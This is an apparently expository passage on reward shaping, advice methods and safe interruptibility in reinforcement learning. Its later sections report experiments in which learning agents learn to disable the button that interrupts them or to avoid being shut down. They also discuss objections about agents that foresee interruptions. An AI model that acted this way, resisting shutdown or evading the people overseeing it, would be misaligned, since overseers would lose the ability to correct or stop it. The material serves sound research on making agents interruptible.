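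A designer may use a reward function for more than finding its best policy. Skalse and colleagues group two reward functions together if a given computation produces the same result from both. The same change to the rewards can therefore be harmless for one use and harmful for another. If a change doesn't affect a result, it doesn't affect anything computed from that result either. For example, potential-based shaping preserves the differences between action values within a state, so it cannot affect anything that depends only on those differences.

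The table below shows this in the corridor. Its second row is for a learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(10 × Q), so it favours actions with higher values.

| | Original | Potentials 0, 5, 0 | All rewards doubled | Plain bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in s₁ | forward | forward | forward | forward |
| Chance of choosing it | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
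| Best return from s₀ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Best return from s₁ | 1 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

All three changes preserve the best policy. But the plain bonus makes the two actions in s₁ almost equally good, so a learner that chooses with some randomness turns back nearly half the time. Shaping doesn't change the learner's choices, but it reverses whether s₀ or s₁ looks like the better starting position. Someone who uses the shaped rewards to compare the two positions, or two recordings that begin in different places, gets the wrong answer.

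### Bonuses for curiosity

Many deep learners receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for finding something they cannot predict. This bonus, called intrinsic motivation, helps when the task's own reward is rare. But it is not normally a difference of potentials, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) warns that it can change which policies are optimal. The paper converts the bonus into potential form, which in effect lets the learner keep its bonuses until the last step of the episode and then subtracts them all. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises this by allowing the subtraction to be spread over several steps, as long as every bonus is subtracted in full before the episode ends and never before the learner receives it.

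The penalty that cancels an earlier bonus has to make up for discounting, so it grows with the delay between them. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 324 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 26. Both methods also assume that episodes end and that a bonus does not depend on what the learner does afterwards.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops these assumptions. Its method separately estimates the task reward and the bonus that each action leads to. If an action looks worse than the current policy by task reward alone, the method cuts that action's bonus until the action is also worse overall. According to Bahrpeyma, this retained the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, where the earlier conversions did no better than learning without a bonus. However, the method's guarantee depends on the learner's own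 estimates and on training that settles into a stable policy.

### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Rare rewards are also a problem in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a program checks the final answer. Several papers from 2026 therefore reward intermediate steps and cite the shaping theorem as justification, some more cautiously than others.

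*TACO* (2026) trains models that use tools. A probe estimates how well the model would do if it answered at a given point, and each step earns a reward equal to the resulting change in this estimate. With γ = 1, this reward is a difference of potentials. But the training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others, so the paper treats the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole procedure. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is similarly careful. Its ideal potential stays high until the first error in a proof and then drops sharply, but calculating it would require the true value of every partial proof. *Length Value Model* (2026) builds a potential from a model of answer length and recommends training that model beforehand and keeping it fixed.

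Exact shaping can help only if the training method uses the rewards of individual steps, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every answer to a given prompt. Suppose a partial answer's potential rises from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.7, and returns to 0 at the end. The shaping rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to zero. In general, they add up to −Φ of the prompt, which cancels out when answers to that prompt are compared. If a method scores whole answers and the extra reward still makes a difference, the extra reward was not invariant.

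*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) seems to run into this. It defines the potential as a score for reasoning quality, sets it to zero for the prompt, and adds up the differences over the whole answer. The sum is the quality score of the finished response, which the paper uses as a bonus. The paper presents a policy invariance theorem for this bonus, but the bonus is the final potential, which Grześ requires to be zero. The bonus therefore changes the objective, because two correct answers that were equally good under the original reward are no longer equal if one has a higher quality score. The designers may well want this, since it favours better reasoning.

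Other projects openly use extra rewards that lack this guarantee. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses progress rewards that do not meet the theorem's conditions, because exact potentials are rarely available for tasks such as navigating websites. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions written by a language model and claims no invariance for them. It considers per-step bonuses especially risky because they can make longer episodes yield more reward. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids that problem but can still change which route is best.

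### A helper that changes the transitions

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for any transition probabilities, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) emphasises, but the proof compares two tasks with the same probabilities. It therefore does not apply to a helper who also changes those probabilities by catching, carrying or overriding the learner.

The robot on the ledge shows how little shaping can do in that case. With a helper who catches every slip, the road returns 6 and the ledge returns 10. Suppose the starting point has a potential of 3, the final states have a potential of 0, and all other states have any potentials. With no discounting, shaping subtracts 3 from every return, so the road now returns 3 and the ledge returns 7 with the helper and −2 without. The robot still takes the ledge when the helper is there. No other choice of potentials would bring it back to the road,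 because shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the transitions the robot trains with, even if that policy is best only because the helper catches the robot's slips.

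## Using arbitrary advice without changing what is optimal

Potential-based shaping requires a number for every state, but people usually give advice about actions. A cycling teacher can shout "lean left" without knowing what number to assign to the rider's current position. A helper can turn such advice directly into a reward, such as 1 point each time the learner follows it, but this is the kind of plain bonus that led the bicycle learner to ride in circles.

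Behboudian and colleagues say a better method should accept any reward function as advice, keep the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. By "good" they mean only that the advice rewards optimal actions more often than others.

### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a potential to each combination of state and action. If the learner takes action a in state s and then a′ in s′, the shaping reward is

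F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms cancel along a path as they do for ordinary potentials, and what remains is −Φ(s, a):

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Unlike with ordinary potentials, the amount subtracted can differ between actions in the same state, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares those actions.

In position s₁ of the corridor, stepping forward has a value of 1 and stepping back has a value of 0.81. Suppose a helper recommends stepping forward by giving it a potential of 1, and leaves all other potentials at 0. The shaped values are then 0 for forward and 0.81 for back. A learner that doesn't add the potential back before choosing an action will do the opposite of what the helper recommended.

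The advice helps because Q′ starts at 0, so the learner at first chooses by Φ alone and tries the advised actions. After that, Q′ + Φ changes exactly as an unshaped Sarsa learner's estimates would, which follows from substituting F into the Sarsa update. The helper has again given the learner a head start, this time for individual actions.

A helper still cannot directly specify what to reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who recommends the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and there is no discounting, the shaping reward for that step is 1 − 1 = 0.

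### A potential learned from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to be able to specify the extra reward itself. Let A(s, a) be that reward, which can be any bounded function. The learner keeps a second table, Φ, and updates it as if its reward were −A. Once the table has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging the terms gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward, so the learner receives a difference of potentials that equals the advice on average. The method is called dynamic potential-based advice because Φ changes during training.

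They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner and advice that gave a reward of 1 for every step right or down. With the advice as a plain bonus, the learner got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered how to collect the bonus without finishing. With the learned potentials, it improved much faster than a learner without advice. The method also did best of five methods at balancing a pole on a cart, where the advice was to push the cart towards the side the pole was leaning to.

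They concluded from their proof that the learner only has to add back Φ₀, the potential at the start of training. If the table starts at zero, there is nothing to add, and the learner can choose the action with the highest shaped value.

Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong. The cancellation starts at step t, when the learner takes action a in state s, so the remainder is −Φₜ(s, a). Φ₀ is therefore the right correction only for the first action of training, and at every later step the learner has to add back the current potential, Φₜ(s, a).

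The two claims for the method also contradict each other, because no method can pass on an arbitrary bonus in full and still preserve the optimal policy. If the shaping reward equals A on average, a learner that acts on the shaped values alone is maximising the task reward plus the bonus A. The original experiments did not expose the problem because they used good advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. Their bad expert gave the learner a bonus of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, reaching the goal is worth 1, while stepping away and coming back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, if the learner counts the bonus. Averaged over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, and raising the initial exploration rate from 10% to 30% or 50% did not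 help. The corrected method, which adds back Φₜ, found the optimal policy.

With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. The first advised step shows why. Q′ and Φ both start at zero, and Φ has a learning rate of 0.1, as in the experiment. When the learner takes the advised action, that action's potential falls to −0.1 because Φ learns from −A. The shaping reward for that step still uses potentials of zero, so Q′ stays at 0. When the learner adds the potential back, the advised action has a value of −0.1 and looks worse than actions the learner has never tried. This error disappears only once Φ stops changing, and by then the advice no longer has any effect.

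### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The learner keeps two tables. It learns Q from the task reward, as if there were no helper, and it learns Φ from the advice. (Φ now has its natural sign, so a high value means that the helper approves.) The two meet only when the learner chooses an action, which is the one with the highest

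Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. After C episodes it is zero, and the learner chooses actions using Q alone.

On the 2-by-2 grid, this method found the optimal policy even with the bad expert. Good advice helped it learn slightly faster, although the task is so small that a learner hardly needs help. The gains were clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task, where the method learned faster than both plain Sarsa and the corrected version of the older method.

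However, the researchers chose C after trying several values. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice, so a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell which value to use.

When nobody is there to catch the robot, the road is worth 6 and the ledge 1. Suppose the robot already knows this, but bad advice gives the ledge an extra 10. The robot then takes the ledge as long as 10ξ is above 5. If C is 100, it does so for the first 50 trips, with a total expected loss of 250 and about 15 falls. If C is 200, the loss and the number of falls both double.

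### What withdrawing the advice guarantees

After C episodes, the learner is an ordinary Sarsa learner with unusual starting estimates. Sarsa's convergence theorem holds for any starting estimates, so the learner will eventually find the optimal policy. But the same argument applies to almost any help that ends, even the bicycle's faulty bonus if the researchers switched it off and let the learner ride for long enough. This kind of invariance holds in the limit but doesn't bound how long the learner takes to recover. Potential-based shaping gives a stronger guarantee, because Q′ and Q differ by a known amount at every point in training.

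Explicit shaping is still better than switching off a bonus. Q never contains the bonus, so the learner doesn't have to unlearn it. This advantage is larger for Q-learning than for Sarsa, because Sarsa's estimates reflect the bad moves the advice caused, and Sarsa has to revise them after the advice is gone.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested the fading weight on a harder problem, applying it to a curiosity bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and reducing it to zero by halfway through training. The learner did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. In this game, the learner needs the bonus to keep finding the rare rewards. This was not quite the original method, since the weight scaled the bonus itself and not a separate term in the choice of action. Still, the theorem's guarantee of eventual recovery did not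 help within the training time available.

The best method in that comparison instead kept the bonus throughout and gradually phased in the paper's correction for misleading bonuses. Over 20 runs, it beat even the learner that kept its full curiosity bonus with no correction.

### Letting the returns set the weight

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The learner follows either its own estimates Q or the advice values Φ, then uses the episode's return to judge the one it followed. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines a gambler plays while trying to find the best one.

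Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but a learner's own policy starts badly and improves. In one test on a 20-by-20 grid, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and each step subtracts 0.1. Well-meaning but poor advice leads the learner to a nearer corner that gives only 5. Following the advice scores about 3 and going to the goal scores about 96, but a beginner that reaches neither within the 2,000-step limit scores −200. A standard method that usually picks the option with the best record so far kept following the advice.

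The simplest of the three remedies tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the advice and the learner's own policy. If the average return from following the advice drops below the average from the learner's own policy, the method discards the advice permanently. It never discards the learner's own policy, so the learner can't keep following bad advice forever.

The other two assume that returns can only rise with practice and forecast how high each option's return could get. One keeps tossing the coin until the optimistic forecast for the advice falls below the pessimistic forecast for the learner's own policy. The other always picks the option with the higher optimistic forecast. With the poor advice, this last method found the distant goal almost as quickly as a learner without advice, while the more cautious one took longer. With advice that pointed directly away from the goal,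 the simple coin-tossing method did best because it dropped the advice almost immediately. All three sped up learning when the advice was good.

These methods don't require knowing beforehand how good the advice is, but their forecasts assume that the returns from one option don't depend on how often the learner has tried the other. This assumption is doubtful, since advice is useful precisely because the learner improves its own estimates in episodes where it follows the helper. The simple method doesn't need this assumption, but it can drop a good helper after an unlucky result.

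### Suggested actions on a budget

A helper can also suggest actions without adding any reward. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a program that had already learned a task watched a beginner and told it what to do a limited number of times. The learner took the suggested action and updated its estimates as usual. Q-learning and Sarsa allow exploratory actions, so they can treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration".

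The budget was 1,000 suggestions in the video game Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways of spending it:

- **Early advising** uses up the budget in the first states the learner meets.
- **Importance advising** waits for states where the choice matters, which it measures as the gap between the highest and lowest action values in the helper's own table.
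- **Mistake correcting** also requires the learner to announce its next action, and uses a suggestion only if that action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising** does the same with a guess at the learner's next action.

Mistake correcting generally worked best. In Pac-Man, predictive advising came close when the helper and learner represented the game in the same way, and about 80% of its guesses were right. In Mountain Car, only about half of the guesses were right, and predictive advising lost most of its advantage. Torrey and Taylor gave the learners low initial estimates because a learner that starts with high ones tends to try everything else before it repeats an advised action.

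The experiments measured progress in separate episodes without the helper, so the results reflect the learner's own performance. Some learners had a more informative description of the game than their helpers. These learners benefited from the advice and then outperformed the helpers.

Suggestions affect only which experiences a Q-learner collects. If the helper suggests a bad action, the learner takes it, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate for that action. This wastes time, but it gives the learner accurate information about the action. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) uses a particularly harsh form of bad advice for its Q-learner, with an inaccurate helper that always recommends the worst action it knows.

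Sarsa is more vulnerable because its updates use the suggested actions, so its estimates reflect the value of acting with a helper until the budget runs out and further experience corrects them. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026), a language model suggests actions in small grid tasks with written instructions, and the limit of 60 calls renews each episode. An on-policy learner with such a budget could keep learning the value of advised behaviour for as long as training lasts.

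Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, put a helper's knowledge into the reward instead. The task was to catch a randomly moving prey on a grid, with a reward of −1 per step. When the helper subtracted a further 10 for every action it considered suboptimal, the learner improved quickly but levelled off below what plain Q-learning eventually achieved. Reid suspected that the helper was still punishing small departures from its own policy that were improvements. Punishing only the worst action sped up learning less but also did less harm later. Adding a positive reward for the action the helper considered best severely slowed learning and may have stopped it. Reid guessed that the learner ignored the prey and went where it could collect the added reward.

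Advice can also change the value estimates directly. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses its limited advice in the states where the learner is most uncertain. When the learner uses an advised action, the method makes a normal update and then raises that action's value until it exceeds the others by a small margin. This strengthens the advice but removes the protection against bad advice. In the corridor, if a helper recommended stepping back from s₁, the method would raise that action's value from 0.81 to just over 1. The learner would then prefer stepping back for as long as the method kept applying the advice, even if experience repeatedly showed that another action was better.

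*When and What to Teach* (2026) goes further by training the learner on a helper's successful attempts as well as its own results. The learner, a program that carries out tasks on websites, first tries a task alone. If it fails, the system can pay for a stronger model to attempt the same task. A successful attempt becomes a positive example to contrast with the learner's failed one. The helper never changes the learner's own attempt.

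Advice that leaves the rewards unchanged does not guarantee that the learner will perform well without the helper. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot that could observe only part of its own state, with guidance from a network trained on the standard version of the task. The robot's average reward per episode was about 2,500 with the guidance and about 1,400 without it. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, since there may be no policy that can reach 2,500 using only the robot's limited observations.

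## Interrupting a learner without biasing what it learns

A learner can overcome bad advice by trying the alternatives, but it has no choice when a person switches it off or takes over its controls. Safety may require such interruptions, and they don't change the reward function. But they do change what the learner experiences, so it may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong worked out which learners do this and how to prevent it.

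Their warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, and the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot does better by staying in and sorting. The designers wanted the opposite, which is why they gave carrying the higher reward. Any chance of a shutdown above 40% reverses the ranking. (This assumes that a trip takes as long as sorting a box. If it took twice as long, sorting would be better even in dry weather.)

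*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that deleting every episode that contains an interruption, and learning from the rest, can create a new bias. The robot on the ledge slips on 30% of its trips. If a helper catches every slip and the training program deletes those trips, all the remaining ones reach the goal. The ledge then appears to be worth 10, compared with 6 for the road, so the robot takes the ledge and needs catching more often. Even if the helper misses one slip in ten, which leaves a few falls in the data, the ledge still appears to be worth about 8.8.

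### Making the interruption the learner's own action

Orseau and Armstrong solve this by treating an interruption as a change in the learner's behaviour rather than in its environment. In the original set-up, the robot's data contain steps where it tried to carry a box and ended up inside with no reward. If the shutdown signal instead makes the robot temporarily follow a different policy, such as "go inside and stop", the data contain steps where it went inside and earned nothing, which is no evidence against carrying boxes.

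They describe this with an interruption scheme, which has three parts. The function I(h) determines whether to interrupt after a history h, for example because someone has pressed a button or a sensor has detected a cliff edge. The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions during the interruption. The number θₜ (theta), between 0 and 1, limits how likely an interruption is to take effect at step t. If π is the learner's own policy, the probability that it actually takes action a is

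θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

If someone presses the button (I(h) = 1) and θₜ is 0.9, the robot obeys nine times out of ten and otherwise carries on as before. The designer can set θₜ because it describes how the robot's own program responds to the button, not the probability that someone presses it.

### What safe interruptibility requires

A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop its own policy from approaching the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Let V*ₜ be the highest expected return available from the learner's situation at step t without further interruptions, and let V^πₜ be the expected return of the learner's own policy from the same situation, also without interruptions. For every I and every π_INT, there must be a sequence θₜ that rises to 1 and for which, with probability 1,

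V*ₜ − V^πₜ → 0 as t → ∞

A weaker version requires only that the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero, which allows a learner that never stops exploring. In both versions, safe interruptibility is a form of independence from help that holds in the limit, so it does not restrict what the learner does early in training.

Armstrong had earlier proposed compensatory rewards to cancel the effect of an intervention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) contrasts the new approach, in which the helper changes only what the learner does, with work on learners that are indifferent to changes in their goals.

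A two-state example shows why the policy that earns the most under interruptions can fail the definition. The discount factor is 0.5, and the learner starts in state s₁. Action b earns 0.9 and keeps the learner in s₁. Action a earns 1 and takes it to s₂, where action a earns 1 again. But in s₂ the helper may interrupt and force the learner to take action b, which earns 0 there.

| Policy | Return without interruptions | Return with θ of at least 0.5 |
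|---|---|---|
| Always choose a | 2 | less than 1.75 |
| Choose b in s₁ | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The figure of 1.75 is an upper limit. The first step earns 1, and the second earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if every later step earned 1, together they would add only 0.5 after discounting.

While the interruptions continue, the learner earns more by staying in s₁, where nobody interrupts it. But if the interruptions stopped, that policy would be 0.2 worse than the best one, and this gap never shrinks. A safely interruptible learner therefore has to choose a, even though it earns less while the interruptions continue.

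### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

When the helper forces action b in s₂, a Q-learner lowers its estimate for b in s₂, which is correct because b earns nothing there. Its estimate for a in s₂ does not change. To evaluate a in s₁, it uses the best action in s₂, which is still a, and gets 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Its estimate for b in s₁ is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it chooses a in s₁.

Sarsa updates its estimates using the next action actually taken. In s₂ this is the forced action b at least half the time, so Sarsa's estimate for a in s₁ settles below 1.75. Its estimate for b in s₁ settles at 1.8, so it learns to avoid the interruptions.

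Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, and call the result Safe Sarsa. When Safe Sarsa needs a next action for its update, it draws one from its own policy, even if the helper has forced a different action. The expected update then no longer depends on θ, so the estimates converge to the same values as they would without interruptions. They prove that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are, as long as the learner keeps exploring enough.

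These results depend on how the program records an interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small simulated warehouse where the path to the goal runs through a narrow corridor. On one square of the corridor, the learner has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the episode ends, losing 1 point of reward per step. It can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the interruption. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button, while Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, did not. But the researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed ("up") instead of the one the learner had proposed ("left"). Otherwise, Rainbow would have treated getting stuck as a result of going left.

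Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, found that even a Q-learner can learn to disable the button that interrupts it. Their robot earned a reward of 10 per step in one square of a grid and −1 per step elsewhere, while a simulated person occasionally pressed the button and steered the robot away by remote control. When the presses began only after training, the robot left the button alone and earned 5,655 per trial, compared with 9,967 without interruptions. When the presses happened during training, it learned to disable the button first and earned 9,945. One would expect this if the remote control counted as part of the environment.

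Their remedy hides the interruption from the learner. Pressing the button connects the learner to a simulation, where it keeps working and earning rewards until a frozen copy of its policy has brought the real robot back to work. The robot never learned to disable the button under this method. The delay before reconnecting matters, because the robot disabled the button every time in a variant where the researchers moved the button, removed the penalty for walking, and reconnected the learner as soon as the person released the button. The method also needs a simulation that the learner cannot tell apart from reality, which is easy to build for a grid but much harder for a street.

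The theorems don't cover interruptions that end the episode, because no substitute policy takes over. Möhn tested this case on the pole-balancing task in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, ending the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With Q-learning, the cart's average position shifted from −0.07 to −0.16, away from the interruptions, and it shifted in the same direction with a variant of Sarsa. Möhn considered the results inconclusive, partly because the positions took a very long time to stabilise.

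### The button has to fail sometimes

The convergence proofs require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A helper who always blocks an action makes this impossible, so θₜ has to approach 1 slowly enough that the learner still tries the blocked action infinitely often.

In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong proved sufficient, a learner that has visited a state n times explores with probability c/√n, and θ, the chance that an interruption takes effect, is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The learner tries an action that neither its own policy nor the helper favours only if it explores when the interruption fails. The chance of this is cc′/n, divided among the available actions. The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the learner is guaranteed to try the action infinitely many times. If θ rose as fast as 1 − 1/n, the chance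 would shrink like 1/n^1.5. The sum of 1/n^1.5 never exceeds about 2.6, so the learner might stop trying the action altogether.

Even the permitted schedule is very slow. Suppose there are four actions, both constants are 1, and the helper tries to interrupt on every visit. In the first million visits to a state, an action that neither the learner nor the helper favours gets about 3.6 tries on average, while the interruption fails about 2,000 times. A smaller c′ makes the failures rarer but reduces the tries in the same proportion. Riedl and Harrison also object that designers have to find a suitable schedule by experiment.

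This is a serious problem if the interruption is meant to prevent a disaster. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff, loses 1 point per step, and starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. As it learns that ordinary steps have negative values, stepping off the cliff begins to look like the best option. Each time it tries, a helper makes it step back instead. Because the program records the action the robot took, the estimate for stepping off stays at 0, and the robot steps off the cliff as soon as the helper leaves. Recording the proposed action would not help, since the robot would then learn that trying to step off leads to a harmless step back.

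The designer can avoid this by giving dangerous actions low starting estimates, but then the knowledge of the danger comes from the designer rather than from learning. The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Langlois and Everitt add that when a helper can change actions arbitrarily, no general rule guarantees enough exploration. Occasional random actions are not enough, because the helper may override them.

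Interruptions can't bias a policy that has stopped learning. A designer can therefore train a robot without interruptions, freeze its policy and then add a stop button that always works. The problem remains when the robot keeps learning after deployment, or when training without interruptions would be too dangerous.

### Several learners

Interruptions can bias even a learner that nobody interrupts. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns rewards for speed and loses some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps both cars moving fast.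 Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road.

Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm does not solve this, because each car learns from what the other does. The definition of safe interruptibility must also change, since each car's best policy depends on the other's, and the two may never settle on fixed policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace the requirement that learners become optimal with two others: learners must still try every action infinitely often as θ rises to 1, and θ must not affect how a learner updates its estimates, given the current estimates, the state and the action.

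Q-learners meet this condition if each can see all the others' actions. If they see only their own, they fail even in a simple game where two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point when their choices match. Suppose the second learner prefers 0 but chooses at random on 10% of steps. The first learner then earns 0.95 on average by choosing 0. If a helper forces the second learner to choose 1 on 90% of steps, the first learner's average drops to 0.095 and it cannot tell why.

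El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signaling to every learner when any of them is interrupted, so that they can all ignore that step. This works because, in their model, whether an interruption happens does not depend on how the action turns out, so the remaining steps are still a fair sample. Deleting the ledge robot's interrupted trips failed because the helper steps in only after a slip, so the deleted trips are exactly the bad ones.

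However, ignoring every step in which any learner is interrupted can discard most of the data. If a helper tries to interrupt three learners on every step and each responds with probability 0.9, only one step in a thousand is free of interruptions. With ten learners, it is one in ten billion. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that real helpers would interrupt far less often. They also acknowledge that interruptions can still push the learners towards one equilibrium instead of another, because some actions get more updates than others.

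### Learners that can foresee the button

Orseau and Armstrong describe an ideal learner that would not resist being shut down, although some researchers worry that a very intelligent learner would, because a shutdown reduces its expected reward. No real computer could run this learner, but in theory it can cope with any deterministic environment a computer program could generate. It goes through a list of all such programs, acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a while.

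They proved that this learner is safely interruptible in the weaker sense, with θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). Its exploration periods get longer over time, and infinitely many of them are not interrupted. Any wrong program that keeps reducing the learner's reward therefore eventually makes a false prediction, and the learner discards it. They had to make the learner explore more often than it did in its original design, because the original would have required θₜ to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, θₜ would be only 0.62 in the original design, compared with 0.93 in their version.

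The ideal learner accepts interruptions for much the same reason as a Q-learner. The programs on its list predict how the world responds to its actions, but an interruption replaces the actions. When the learner plans, it assumes that it will carry out its plan.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the approach works only if the learner's states exclude both the learner itself and the shutdown signals. This requirement seems too strong for the signals, since Rainbow could have reached the button in the warehouse corridor but had no reason to. But the objection is right about the learner itself. A learner that could predict its own future actions, including the forced ones, could work out that interruptions will reduce its reward and that disabling the button would prevent this.

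Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, similarly objects that the method only changes what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not help with a learner that foresees one. He adds that a learner able to reflect on its own program would have no reason to keep the part that makes it interruptible. The ideal learner partly answers the first point, because it plans far ahead and still does not resist. But it fails to foresee interruptions only because its designers left them out of everything it can predict.

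*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for learners that maximise a single reward, no reward function can satisfy all five standard conditions for accepting correction across a broad class of problems that include a shutdown action. This does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong, because a safely interruptible learner does not maximise the reward it will actually get. In the two-state example, it gets less than 1.75 when it could get 1.8. Its safety comes from the learning algorithm, so a designer who switched to a different algorithm could lose that safety without changing the reward.

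Designers can also protect the interruption mechanism itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning process, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This limits the learner's ability to resist an interruption and complements safe interruptibility, which removes its incentive to resist.

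A learner that ignores future interruptions cannot prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people shut down for an hour every night at 2 a.m. Its designers would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but a safely interruptible robot might start a long job at 1:59. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

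## How different learning algorithms respond when their actions are overridden

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems cover interruptions in which another policy temporarily takes control. Helpers can also override actions in other ways, such as by blocking a single dangerous action or inspecting the learner's whole policy before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt built a more general model of overrides and used it to predict which algorithms ignore the helper and which learn to get around it.

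### The modified-action process

Langlois and Everitt's model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the usual five parts of a Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the learner ends up taking action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a helper, it equals π(a | s). Suppose a policy chooses left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, and a helper turns half of the left moves into right moves. The learner then goes left 40% of the time and right 60% of the time. Langlois and Everitt call the 80–20 policy virtual and the 40–60 policy empirical.

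The function takes the whole policy as its input, so it can describe a supervisor who studies a neural network's internal activity and lets the network act only if satisfied. It can also describe unintended changes, such as a worn-out motor or damage that a robot does to itself. Designers want a robot to ignore the supervisor's overrides when it learns, but they also want it to learn not to damage itself.

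### Four objectives that come apart

There are several ways to define the best policy. In an ordinary task, these definitions all give the same policies, so it doesn't matter which one an algorithm uses. When a helper changes the learner's actions, the definitions can give different policies.

**Reward maximisation** means finding the policy with the highest average return, whatever happens between the learner's choice and the reward. Evolution strategies do this by testing many variants of a policy and moving towards those with the highest total reward, without looking at individual actions. The target is the best policy given the helper's behaviour, although a local search can get stuck before reaching it.

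**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. It asks for action values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

and for a policy that takes the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for the task without the helper. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to it if the learner takes every action in every state infinitely often. This extends the earlier result on interruptions to any kind of override, even one that depends on the whole policy.

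The last two objectives replace the maximum with the value of the next action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

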